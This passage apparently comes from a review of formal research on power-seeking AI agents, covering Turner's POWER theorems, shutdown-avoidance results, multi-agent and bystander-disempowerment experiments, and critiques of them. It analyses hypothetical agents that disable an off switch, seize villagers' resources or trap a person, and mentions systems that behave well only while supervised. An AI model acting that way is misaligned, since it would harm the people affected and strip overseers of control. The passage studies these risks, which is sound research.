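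Corollary 6.14 guarantees the result for only half of each orbit, however many end states there are. Turner and colleagues asked whether the tendency is stronger in an environment that allows a million suitable swaps than in one that allows a single swap. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which also extends the theory beyond optimal policies, shows that it is. In the example environment, avoiding the terminal state maximises average reward for at least three-quarters of every orbit.

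### Pac-Man and the vase

The paper's best-known example uses the rules of Pac-Man without the game's usual score. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. Moving into a ghost leads to one such state, while surviving leaves many other places to end up. By Corollary 6.14, optimal policies for average reward therefore tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions do not resemble the game's score.

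The argument shows only that Pac-Man tends to avoid immediate death. He may still do best by dying later, because each later death has its own final screen and a reward function may give one of those screens the highest reward. Suppose there are 1,000 outcomes with different rewards, each equally likely to be best: 1 immediate death, 900 later deaths and 99 ways to stay in the game for ever. Immediate death is best in 1 case out of 1,000, but death at some point is best in 901.

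The Pac-Man argument also relies on ghosts that move predictably. If a ghost moves at random, a player who survives this turn may not be able to guarantee any particular final screen, because the screen shows where the ghosts were. Moving into the ghost still leads to one screen for certain, so the larger set of options would then not contain an exact copy of the smaller one. Most reward functions may still favour survival, but this theorem doesn't prove that they do.

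In a subtler case, a robot can take its next step forward either carefully or carelessly, and the careless step breaks a vase. Both steps end on the same square. After the careless step, the robot can move around a room with a broken vase. After the careful step, it can make the same movements with the vase whole, and it can also break the vase later.

We can pair each state in which the vase is broken with the matching state in which it is whole. If a reward function makes the careless step strictly better, swapping the rewards within each pair makes the careful step strictly better. So under most reward functions, not breaking the vase yet is at least as good as breaking it. Proposition 6.9 doesn't quite cover this case, because the robot can reach the same states by other moves, but the swap argument still works for comparing the two steps directly.

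Most reward functions may nevertheless favour breaking the vase eventually. In the room from the earlier examples, a very patient robot does best to end up in one of the broken-vase states for 52% of random reward functions, though it does not need to break the vase at once.

We can infer little about a particular reward function from a claim about most of them. In the original task, a robot that earns reward only for delivering its box still takes the shortest route, which goes through the vase. It does this even though most reward functions in the same orbit may well favour waiting, because it optimises only its own.

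### When the state with more POWER is a detour

Optimal policies do not always tend towards the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in an appendix, where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. With uniform random rewards and a very patient agent, the first action is optimal one-third of the time and the second two-thirds.

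Shah, a co-author of the paper, suggested a story with the same structure. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. They can go from trade school to college, but not the reverse. Only the careers give reward, and all three are equally likely to be the best.

| | College first | Trade school first |
|---|---|---|
| Careers still open | 2 | 3 |
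| Average reward of the best one | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| How often it is the optimal first step | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Trade school keeps every career open, so it has more POWER than college. But two-thirds of the time, a person's best career needs a college degree, and they reach it sooner by going straight to college. In that case, even a patient person has no reason to accept the delay of going to trade school first.

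The two measures differ because POWER averages over goals, while optimality counts the goals for which each choice is best. Starting at trade school causes only a short delay if the student's goal calls for a college career, but starting at college permanently rules out the third career if the goal calls for that one. The few large losses outweigh the many small ones in the average, but each goal has equal weight in the count, however large the loss.

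None of the theorems wrongly implies that trade school tends to be the optimal choice. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the student reaches the two college careers one step later through trade school than through college, so the futures don't match. Theorem 6.13 concerns which career the student ends up in, not which school comes first. If neither school led to any of the other's careers, the school with more careers would tend to be optimal and to have more POWER.

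The counterexample also limits the informal claim that an agent will seek resources wherever they are. Whether an agent seeks them depends on where it starts. A detour to gather resources has to be worth the delay for the agent's goal, as it was for the agent that spent five steps without reward to double its later reward.

### Limits of the proof

The theorems apply to finite MDPs in which the agent always knows what state it is in, but Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partly observable. The theorems also require exact symmetries, which an environment generated at random is unlikely to have. These symmetries are more common in structured environments, such as a building with several identical rooms or a game with many similar endings. The theorems don't apply where the symmetries are missing, though the tendency may still exist there.

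The proof also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, but learned policies are rarely optimal. In the paper's example, an agent can go left, where it can easily find two end states, or right, where there are three. But two of the three on the right each require one exact action out of 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find them.

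POWER assumes that the agent knows how to reach every state. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, POWER is 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. For an agent that knows only the end states it is likely to find, the values are 1/2 and 2/3, so left is better. Under the standard definition, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some policy picks the winning number. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best policy the agent knows, but the main theorems don't use it.

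Another limit is that the theorems count every rearrangement within an orbit equally, although designers aren't equally likely to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find the members of the orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but the theorems don't measure this difficulty. Philosophers later objected that we can learn little about real agents from permutations.

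Turner has a partial answer for people who expect designers to prefer simple reward functions. If a program computes a reward function under which the agent gives up options, adding a short instruction that swaps the relevant states produces one under which the agent keeps them. Reward functions that favour keeping options therefore can't all be much more complicated than those that don't. But this guarantee is weak. If each extra bit of program halves a reward function's probability, a 20-bit instruction guarantees the reward functions that favour keeping options only about a millionth of the combined probability of those that don't.

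The conclusions became more cautious over time. In 2019, Turner wrote that his results implied that the farsighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents in the real world are "malign". The 2021 paper states explicitly that its results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online introduction to the theory, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment." He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

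The claim that agents will accumulate resources at other people's expense remains a conjecture. Turner and colleagues write that seeking control will often involve resisting shutdown and "perhaps monopolizing resources". The theorems support the part about shutdown under the conditions above. But they treat everything outside the agent as part of its environment, and POWER measures only what the agent can achieve. If the agent takes fuel that a village needs, its POWER may rise, but the formula has no term for the villagers' options.

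## When one agent's gain is another's loss, from 2020

An agent can gain options without harming anyone. For example, a robot that learns the layout of a town can reach more places without limiting where anyone else can go. If the robot takes the town's only car, it also gains options, but at other people's expense. The robot's POWER rises in both cases, so to explain harmful side effects we also need to know how its actions affect other people's ability to pursue their goals.

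### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020), an essay Turner published under his forum name, proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives."

Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. Almost anything could be a catastrophe for some goal. For an agent that values only worlds in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, one tied shoe is a catastrophe. He argues that human goals are less fragile, because people with energy, time and skill can recover from most setbacks. Events that would ruin our prospects, such as an asteroid strike, would mostly ruin other agents' prospects too. A reward function is unaligned if it has an optimal policy that doesn't do what we want and that stays optimal as the agent becomes more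 patient.

The argument combines two claims. As long as people keep control over the future, they can still get much of what they want in the long run, so a catastrophe requires them to lose that control. And an agent realistically has a reason to take control from people only if this gives it more power to pursue its own goal.

These claims support the "because" in the conjecture better than the "tend to". Joe Collman, a commenter, compared the conjecture to saying that people teleported to the Moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen. That is true, but giving them oxygen wouldn't save them. Similarly, an unaligned agent might still be dangerous without power-seeking incentives. Collman suggested saying instead that if the optimal policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

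Turner uses competition to explain the "tend to". He imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Their reward functions look identical, but each could achieve more if the other weren't using the resources, so they fight. Two people who each want all the coffee would conflict in the same way. Most agents don't want power for its own sake, but Turner thinks most goals call for resources and include no concern for others, so agents compete anyway.

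He allows for exceptions. A reward function under which doing nothing is the only optimal policy may be unaligned, but it is harmless. One that rewards hurting people leads to catastrophe without any need for power. An AI that mismanages a power grid could start a nuclear war by accident. The conjecture also covers only a single capable agent in the real world or a similarly complex environment, so an optimal noughts-and-crosses player is not a counterexample.

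Turner later put the probability that the conjecture is true at 70%, but nobody has proved it.

### A fixed stock

Jacob Stavrianos, who posts as midco, worked with Turner on a version of POWER for several agents. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) defines a player's POWER as the highest expected reward the player could get if everyone else's behaviour were fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have.

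Suppose an AI agent and a village share a reservoir that holds 12 units of water. Each unit is worth 1 to whoever gets it, whatever they want it for. Each side can claim the water or leave it alone. If only one side claims the water, that side gets all 12 units. Otherwise, each side gets 6.

| What happens | Water for the agent and the village | POWER of the agent and the village | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
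| Neither claims | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 24 |
| Only the agent claims | 12 and 0 | 12 and 6 | 18 |
| Both claim | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

When neither side claims the water, either could get all 12 units by claiming it, so the total POWER is twice the amount of water. When only the agent claims it, the village gets nothing, but it could still get 6 units by claiming the water too. When both claim it, neither can do better, and the total POWER equals the amount of water.

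Stavrianos and Turner study games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. They prove that the players' total POWER is at least c, and that it equals c only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where each is already responding in the best way to the others. They also prove that while the players stay at an equilibrium, one can gain POWER only if another loses it.

One commenter called the result obvious. Turner replied that he had doubted it at first, because he expected the total to be constant even when people played badly. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, disliked the implication that a group's total POWER rises as its members play worse. In the example, moving from no claims to two claims halves each side's POWER, although neither side gets less water. POWER measures what each side could do if the other did not react, so an opponent's mistakes count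 as opportunities.

Stavrianos and Turner conjectured a more general principle, "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They proved it only where the rewards add up to a constant.

### When both parties gain

*Scarcity, Conflict, Desire* (1988), a Harvard doctoral dissertation, argues that everyone's power could in principle increase at once, if power means the ability to carry out one's own intentions and not control over other people. POWER is an ability of this kind. A weather forecast, for instance, can improve the harvest of everyone who reads it. Economists call such goods non-rival because one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, whereas water and land are rival.

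Even with rival goods, both sides can gain by trading. Suppose an agent generates 10 units of energy a year and a village picks 10 baskets of fruit, and neither the energy nor the fruit keeps until the next year. One unit of energy and one basket of fruit make a batch of preserves, which either side can sell for 1 unit of money to spend as it likes. Without trade, neither side can make any preserves. If they swap half of what they have, each makes 5 batches a year.

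The agent could instead seize all the fruit. Suppose that overcoming the villagers' resistance uses up 4 units of energy, and the villagers then leave. The agent makes 6 batches in the first year. At γ = 0.99, with one step per year, its totals are:

- Trading every year: 5/(1 − γ) = 500
- Seizing the fruit, if only the villagers can pick it: 6
- Seizing the fruit, if the agent can do the picking for 2 units of energy a year: 6 + 8γ/(1 − γ) = 798

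A patient agent trades with the villagers as long as it needs them, but once it can replace them, trade no longer protects them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow later made a related point, that disempowering people may close off options for an agent. Resistance doesn't protect the villagers much either, because the agent loses energy to it only once. Even if fighting used up all the energy in the first year, the agent's total would still be 792.

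Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model already showed that an agent switches from trade to force when force takes few enough resources. This example also shows that patience can lead to either choice, depending on whether the agent can do without the other party.

An agent may also have a reason to disempower people whose resources it doesn't need. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 a year with γ = 0.99 and has all the water it could use, but the villagers have a 1% chance each year of switching it off. Its expected total reward is then about 50. If it could disable the off switch without losing any reward in the process, that total would rise to 100. Disabling one switch might do the villagers little other harm, but if they could always build another, the agent would have a reason to restrict them much more widely.

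In both cases the danger increases with the agent's ability to overpower or replace others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion from abstract decision theory. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

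### A human and an AI on the same grid

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, tested how the POWER of two agents varies together when they share a gridworld. The experiments, which *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) extends to a maze, assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human seems to stand still. The procedure has four steps:

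1. Draw a random reward function for each agent.
2. Train the human while the AI moves at random, as though the AI were part of nature.
3. Freeze the human's policy and train the AI to do as well as possible alongside it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average each agent's future reward from every pair of positions.

Each agent's POWER is the average, normalised as before. The human's POWER reflects how well the human's old habits work in a world that the AI now exploits.

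Harris then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. A correlation of 1 means that positions that suit one agent suit the other equally well, while a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for the other.

On an open 3×3 grid, the correlation between the agents' POWER was 1 when they had the same goals. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner (0.921) than with their positions reversed (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation fell to about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER when the AI was in a corner. Harris then gave the agents identical goals in some draws and unrelated ones in the rest. The correlation between their POWER was negative until the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

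The maze had 31 cells, including junctions and dead ends. The agents' goals were always unrelated. Harris compared short-sighted agents with patient ones, and agents that could pass through each other with agents that couldn't occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Patient (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

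Physical contact made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed. Each has fewer moves available when the other is next to it, so both do better at a distance. Contact made patient agents more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in the dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Harris noticed that this pattern appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

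Harris calls the negative correlation "instrumental misalignment-by-default", but much of the correlation comes from how he assigns rewards. Each reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI moves, the rewards available to the human all change. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. The experiments therefore show that agents with unrelated goals conflict when those goals concern the same outcomes, but not how often this happens outside the grid.

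The blocked corridor is better evidence of the danger, because there the AI gains from physically restricting the human. But the human's policy is frozen, so it can't learn to avoid the corridor. Harris and simonsdsuo also say they based their conclusions on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran.

### Empowerment

Harris's AI pursues its own goals. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied an assistant that tries to help one person, the user, while a second person, the bystander, shares the space. The assistant knows nothing of the bystander's goals, so the researchers needed a way to measure the bystander's loss without them. They chose empowerment, the information-theoretic measure of control that Turner had contrasted with POWER:

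empowerment(s) = I(actions over the next H steps; state after H steps), starting from s

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. Suppose a person picks one of four directions at random and each leads to a different square. Knowing the direction tells us which of the four squares they reach, so their one-step empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two of the directions, choosing either one leaves the person where they are, and empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If someone freezes the person, it falls to 0 because their choices have no effect.

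Strictly, empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all ways of choosing the actions. That maximum would be 1.58 bits with two directions blocked. Yang and colleagues use "effective empowerment", which is the same quantity calculated for the way the actions are actually chosen.

POWER measures how much reward a person could get, while empowerment measures how much their own actions matter. The two can differ when other people are helping. If your colleagues know what you want and always do it, your POWER is as high as it can be, even if nothing you do has any effect and your empowerment is therefore zero. Turner's definition of a catastrophe matches POWER in this respect. When a commenter suggested that even a benevolent AI takeover would count as a catastrophe, Turner replied that an agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it.

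Relative reachability can also miss a loss of empowerment. For example, a passenger on a bus that stops everywhere can still reach every stop, even if the driver decides when everyone gets off.

### What happened to the bystander

The experiments used 5×5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal square, after which a new goal appeared elsewhere. Both followed a fixed path-planning method. Yang and colleagues trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, or to work out the goal and help the user reach it. Neither objective included the bystander.

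After training, the researchers summed the bystander's discounted empowerment over the episode and compared it with the total alongside an assistant that acted at random. They counted a layout as a case of disempowerment if the total was lower with the trained assistant. They tested 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability, looking three steps ahead to measure empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
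|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Disempowerment occurred in 27% to 96% of layouts, which is probably not enough to support the paper's description of it as a general phenomenon. The definition counts any drop, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would still count as disempowering in about half of the layouts by chance. Most of the figures are close to half, and two are well below it. The layouts also aren't a neutral sample, since the generator places boxes that can trap the user and keeps the others off the bystander's path.

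Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 96%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already accounts for the movements and has less reason to stop them. Among assistants that could freeze people, the goal-inference objective led to disempowerment more than three times as often as the empowerment objective. The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two assistants that could move only adjacent boxes.

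A theorem in the paper sets out when disempowerment has to occur. It depends on how many more times the trained assistant takes actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's than the random assistant does. If there are 10 of these extra actions and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2, the total loss is at least 2. If everything else the assistant does differently adds at most 1.5 to the bystander's empowerment, the bystander still loses at least 0.5 overall. The theorem is little more than arithmetic, but it explains why a narrow passage in the layout causes harm only if the assistant also has a reason to keep blocking it.

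In one of the layouts with the most disempowerment, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved them towards the bystander's goal square, then stood on the square for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it.

In a third layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no need to go there. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline, as with the penalties on side effects. It counts when the trained assistant is compared with a random one, which sometimes moves the box by accident, but it would not count if the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing.

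As a remedy, Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal squares. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

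In one layout examined in detail, both people still did better with the joint assistant than with a random one, so the user gave up only part of the benefit of having an assistant. How much a user should give up depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve, and weighting the two people equally, as the experiment did, is only one possible answer. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes less realistic as more people share the space.

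## From optimal policies to trained agents, from 2022

The 2021 theorems describe optimal policies and give equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function. But a developer who trains a neural network chooses one reward function for a particular purpose, and the resulting policy is usually suboptimal.

A network that earns full reward during training may not pursue that reward afterwards. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives the example of an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had learned to go to the end of the level, which had earned the same reward in training as going to the coin.

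In September 2021, Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of AI agent people want. His next paper dropped the assumption that agents behave optimally, and Krakovna and Kramar then tried to account for the effect of training.

### Retargetable decision procedures

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, treats an agent's way of deciding as a rule. The rule takes in a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and gives a probability for each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the outcome falls in A. The rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ of the parameter that reverses every preference for A:

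if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ)

The swap in the 2021 proof was a rearrangement of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli noticed that the counting step requires only the reversal, so it still works when the agent doesn't choose the best outcome, or even a good one.

The paper's small example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings. Either a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or he survives and finishes at a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which allows six assignments. Death has the highest utility in two of them. In each of those two, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival the best choice. The four resulting assignments are all different, so survival is best in twice as many assignments as death.

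The general theorem works the same way. If n rearrangements each turn a preference for A into a preference for B, and they never produce the same result twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters lead to a preference for B as for A. The rearranged parameters must also be possible inputs to the rule, which matters once training restricts the possible goals.

We can apply several rules to the same six assignments and count how often each makes death or survival more likely.

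| Rule | Death more likely | Survival more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(utility/5) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Choose any ending at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always go to the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

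Only the last rule isn't retargetable, because changing the utilities never changes what it does. An agent following the second rule always picks the ending it values least, yet it still survives in four cases out of six, so the tendency to survive comes from the number of endings and not from good judgement.

The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. In another of the paper's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man runs into the ghost only if the number is 1, so swapping 1 with any other number saves him.

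The theorems cover any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. Such rules include satisficers, which accept anything above a threshold, and quantilisers, which pick at random from the best fraction of their plans. Researchers had proposed both as milder alternatives to maximisers. The paper also covers a simple learner that tries actions, records their rewards and settles on the one that looks best.

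### The case study of Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's case study of reinforcement learning uses Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli analyzed what different algorithms would do in the game but ran no new training.

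The player starts with five actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. An agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will usually die, because at least four times as many reward functions favour one of those four as favour the ladder. An agent that chooses by where it will end up usually climbs down, because it can reach many more places by staying alive. Retargetability therefore produces power-seeking only when the parameter redirects the agent among distant outcomes. If it redirects the agent among immediate actions, the same theorem can imply an early death.

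For distant outcomes, the paper looks at the screen that the player sees after 1,000 steps. Suppose the agent can reach 10 such screens by staying in the first room and 1,000 others only by leaving it. If the agent aims for the screen with the highest reward, at least 100 times as many reward functions make it leave as make it stay. (These two numbers are only for illustration. The real ones are far larger, because the screen also shows the score and the items collected.)

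A learning algorithm has to find those other rooms before they can influence it. Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that depends on the items the player holds at the end, with a fixed value for each kind of item, and compare three levels of ability:

1. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave the first room. Since no assignment of values makes it leave, it isn't retargetable away from that room.
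2. A better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword there. The first room contains only a key. If training produces an agent that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values produces an agent that leaves.
3. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places and explores from them, can probably find many more combinations of items. More changes in the item values would then change where it ends up.

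Turner and Tadepalli speculate from this that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach an agent many different tasks. In 2022 they thought training an agent by reinforcement learning was safe mainly because such agents couldn't yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. On this view, an algorithm may fail to produce power-seeking agents only because it is weak, in which case an improved version would produce them.

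This extrapolation is reasonable but unproven. To apply the result to a real training process, someone would have to show that rearranging the reward redirects the trained agent. Turner and Tadepalli argue by analogy that changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change that person's priorities, and they label the argument speculation. They also exclude agents that share human interests and agents whose decisions can't be retargeted, and they don't see how to apply the theorem to partly observable environments with infinitely many states.

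Like the 2021 results, the theorem gives little information about the particular parameter that a developer chooses. Having more outcomes doesn't by itself make a choice attractive. For example, adding a few atoms to a room vastly increases its number of possible states, but we wouldn't expect a cleaning robot to bring in atoms for that reason.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar account for the developer's choice by asking which goals remain possible after training. In their model, a goal is a reward function the agent has learned, which may differ from the one used to train it. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. A goal is compatible with training if, in every visited state, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that goal.

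In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both meet this condition. Many stranger goals also meet it, because the condition does not directly limit the rewards of unvisited states. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one of the compatible goals and that each is equally likely.

The agent then faces a new situation, where one action leads to a shutdown state and the others lead to further states it has never seen. From there, it can't return to any state it has seen before. All rewards are zero or positive.

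The proof relies on recurrent states, which the agent can reach and then revisit as often as it likes. Suppose a robot in an unfamiliar building can reach a charging bay on its tenth step and return there every ten steps. Its discounted number of visits is

V = γ⁹ + γ¹⁹ + γ²⁹ + … = γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰)

which is 0.59 at γ = 0.9, 1.57 at γ = 0.95 and 9.55 at γ = 0.99. V exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.93, and at that point the argument can begin:

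1. Suppose the robot has learned a goal under which shutting down is strictly best. It would collect the shutdown state's reward once. It could instead have collected the bay's reward V times, so the shutdown reward must be more than V times the bay's reward.
2. Since V is greater than 1, the shutdown reward is larger than the bay's.
3. Swap the two rewards. The robot can now collect the larger one V times by avoiding shutdown, or the smaller one once by accepting it. Accepting is no longer optimal.
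4. The robot visited neither state in training, so the swapped goal fits its training as well as the original did.
5. The same swap works for every other recurrent state with V above 1. Each swap moves the high shutdown reward to a different place, so the new goals are all different.

If there are n such states, the retargetability theorem implies that at least n times as many compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. If all goals are equally likely and ties are ignored, the robot avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine states.

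For example, suppose γ is 0.95, the shutdown reward is 0.8, the bay's reward is 0.3, and all other rewards are 0. Going to the bay is worth 0.3 × 1.57 = 0.47, which is less than 0.8, so the robot shuts down. After the two rewards are swapped, going to the bay is worth 1.26 and shutting down is worth 0.3.

### The assumptions behind the shutdown result

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and invite others to relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that the goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent is patient. The new situation is assumed to be so different from training that the agent can't reach any training state from it.

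The result also depends partly on the shutdown state giving its reward only once, whereas terminal states in the 2021 paper give theirs at every step. If shutdown kept giving reward, that reward would count 20 times at γ = 0.95. After the swap, the robot would get 0.3 × 20 = 6 from shutting down and still only 1.26 from the bay, so the swap wouldn't change its choice. The argument would then hold only for states in which the robot could stay more or less permanently. Giving the reward once is a natural choice if the task ends at shutdown.

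The fourth step also requires that the agent cannot reach the unvisited states from the training states. This is true in CoinRun because the player cannot move the coin. But if the robot could have walked from a training room into the new building, a swap might put a large reward just off its usual route. Its behaviour in training would then no longer be optimal for the swapped goal, so that goal would not be in the compatible set.

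*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) starts instead with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and investigates how fragile this behaviour is. It represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave. In the charging bay example, a small change in the discount factor can undo the behaviour. With the original rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, the robot accepts shutdown at γ = 0.95 but avoids it at γ = 0.99, where the bay is worth 2.87.

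### Whether all compatible goals are equally likely

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mainly objects to the assumption of equal probabilities. Suppose that, for the first time, you come across someone's unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that you will walk away, because you have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. If every goal that fits your past behaviour were equally likely, a goal that favours theft would be as likely as its counterpart that favours walking away. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features such as theft, and that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either.

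Turner had made a similar objection in discussion with Krakovna, citing an experiment in which he and his colleagues studied a network that guided a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Almost all the goals compatible with this training would have sent the mouse somewhere irrelevant in a new maze, such as the bottom-left corner. The actual network tended to send it to the top right and to seek cheese more strongly once it was there. Turner had predicted roughly this from the simpler idea that networks learn motives related to whatever accompanied reward in training.

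Krakovna agreed that the compatible set can't generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, but argued that it can still predict power-seeking. She also expected a system with the motives Turner described to seek some power. She said that the paper concerned standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant to apply to language models.

Counting the functions that fit a network's training data can be a very poor guide to what the network learns. Take addition. There are 100 million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, with 19,999 possible sums. Suppose a network is trained on 992 of these pairs. A function that fits all the examples can give any answer to the other pairs, so almost every such function gets nearly all of them wrong. In practice, networks trained on this task do learn to add numbers they haven't seen. Turner used this example in a later essay against the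 claim that AI systems will probably come to scheme against their developers. He included his own two theorem papers among the counting arguments he considered irrelevant.

The shutdown result doesn't need exactly equal probabilities, though. Suppose that training makes each goal that favours shutdown at most w times as likely as each of the n goals that the swaps produce from it. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then at most

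w/(w + n)

With nine suitable states, the limit is 10% if w = 1 and 50% if w = 9. If w = 100, it is 92%, which is too high to be informative. So the result is still useful if the bias towards accepting shutdown is moderate, but not if it is strong. Thorstad's reply is, in effect, that good training makes w very large, at least where people ask for a shutdown clearly and for good reasons.

Training could also push the other way. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. A system with such a goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This would earn it high reward, which would strengthen that goal. The system would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. If this is right, w could be below 1. The argument assumes a system that already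 has far-reaching goals and understands its own training, so it doesn't supply the missing account of which goals networks learn.

The theorem does not determine how large w is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that Krakovna and Kramar's result still relies on an idealisation, now about compatibility with training rather than optimal behaviour. It treats power-seeking as proven or measured only in settings where this is currently possible, and leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

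### Being trained on a reward and pursuing it

In a 2022 essay, Turner raised a more basic doubt than the one about probabilities, arguing that trained networks do not generally pursue reward. In many training methods, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action.

Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may eventually work out how the button affects it. But if the robot pressed the button, it would only become more inclined to press it in future, and so far nothing has reinforced any interest in doing that.

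Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If a robot earns reward only at a goal that is also the only red object, training favours heading for red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for the number of their descendants, but few people organise their lives around having as many as possible.

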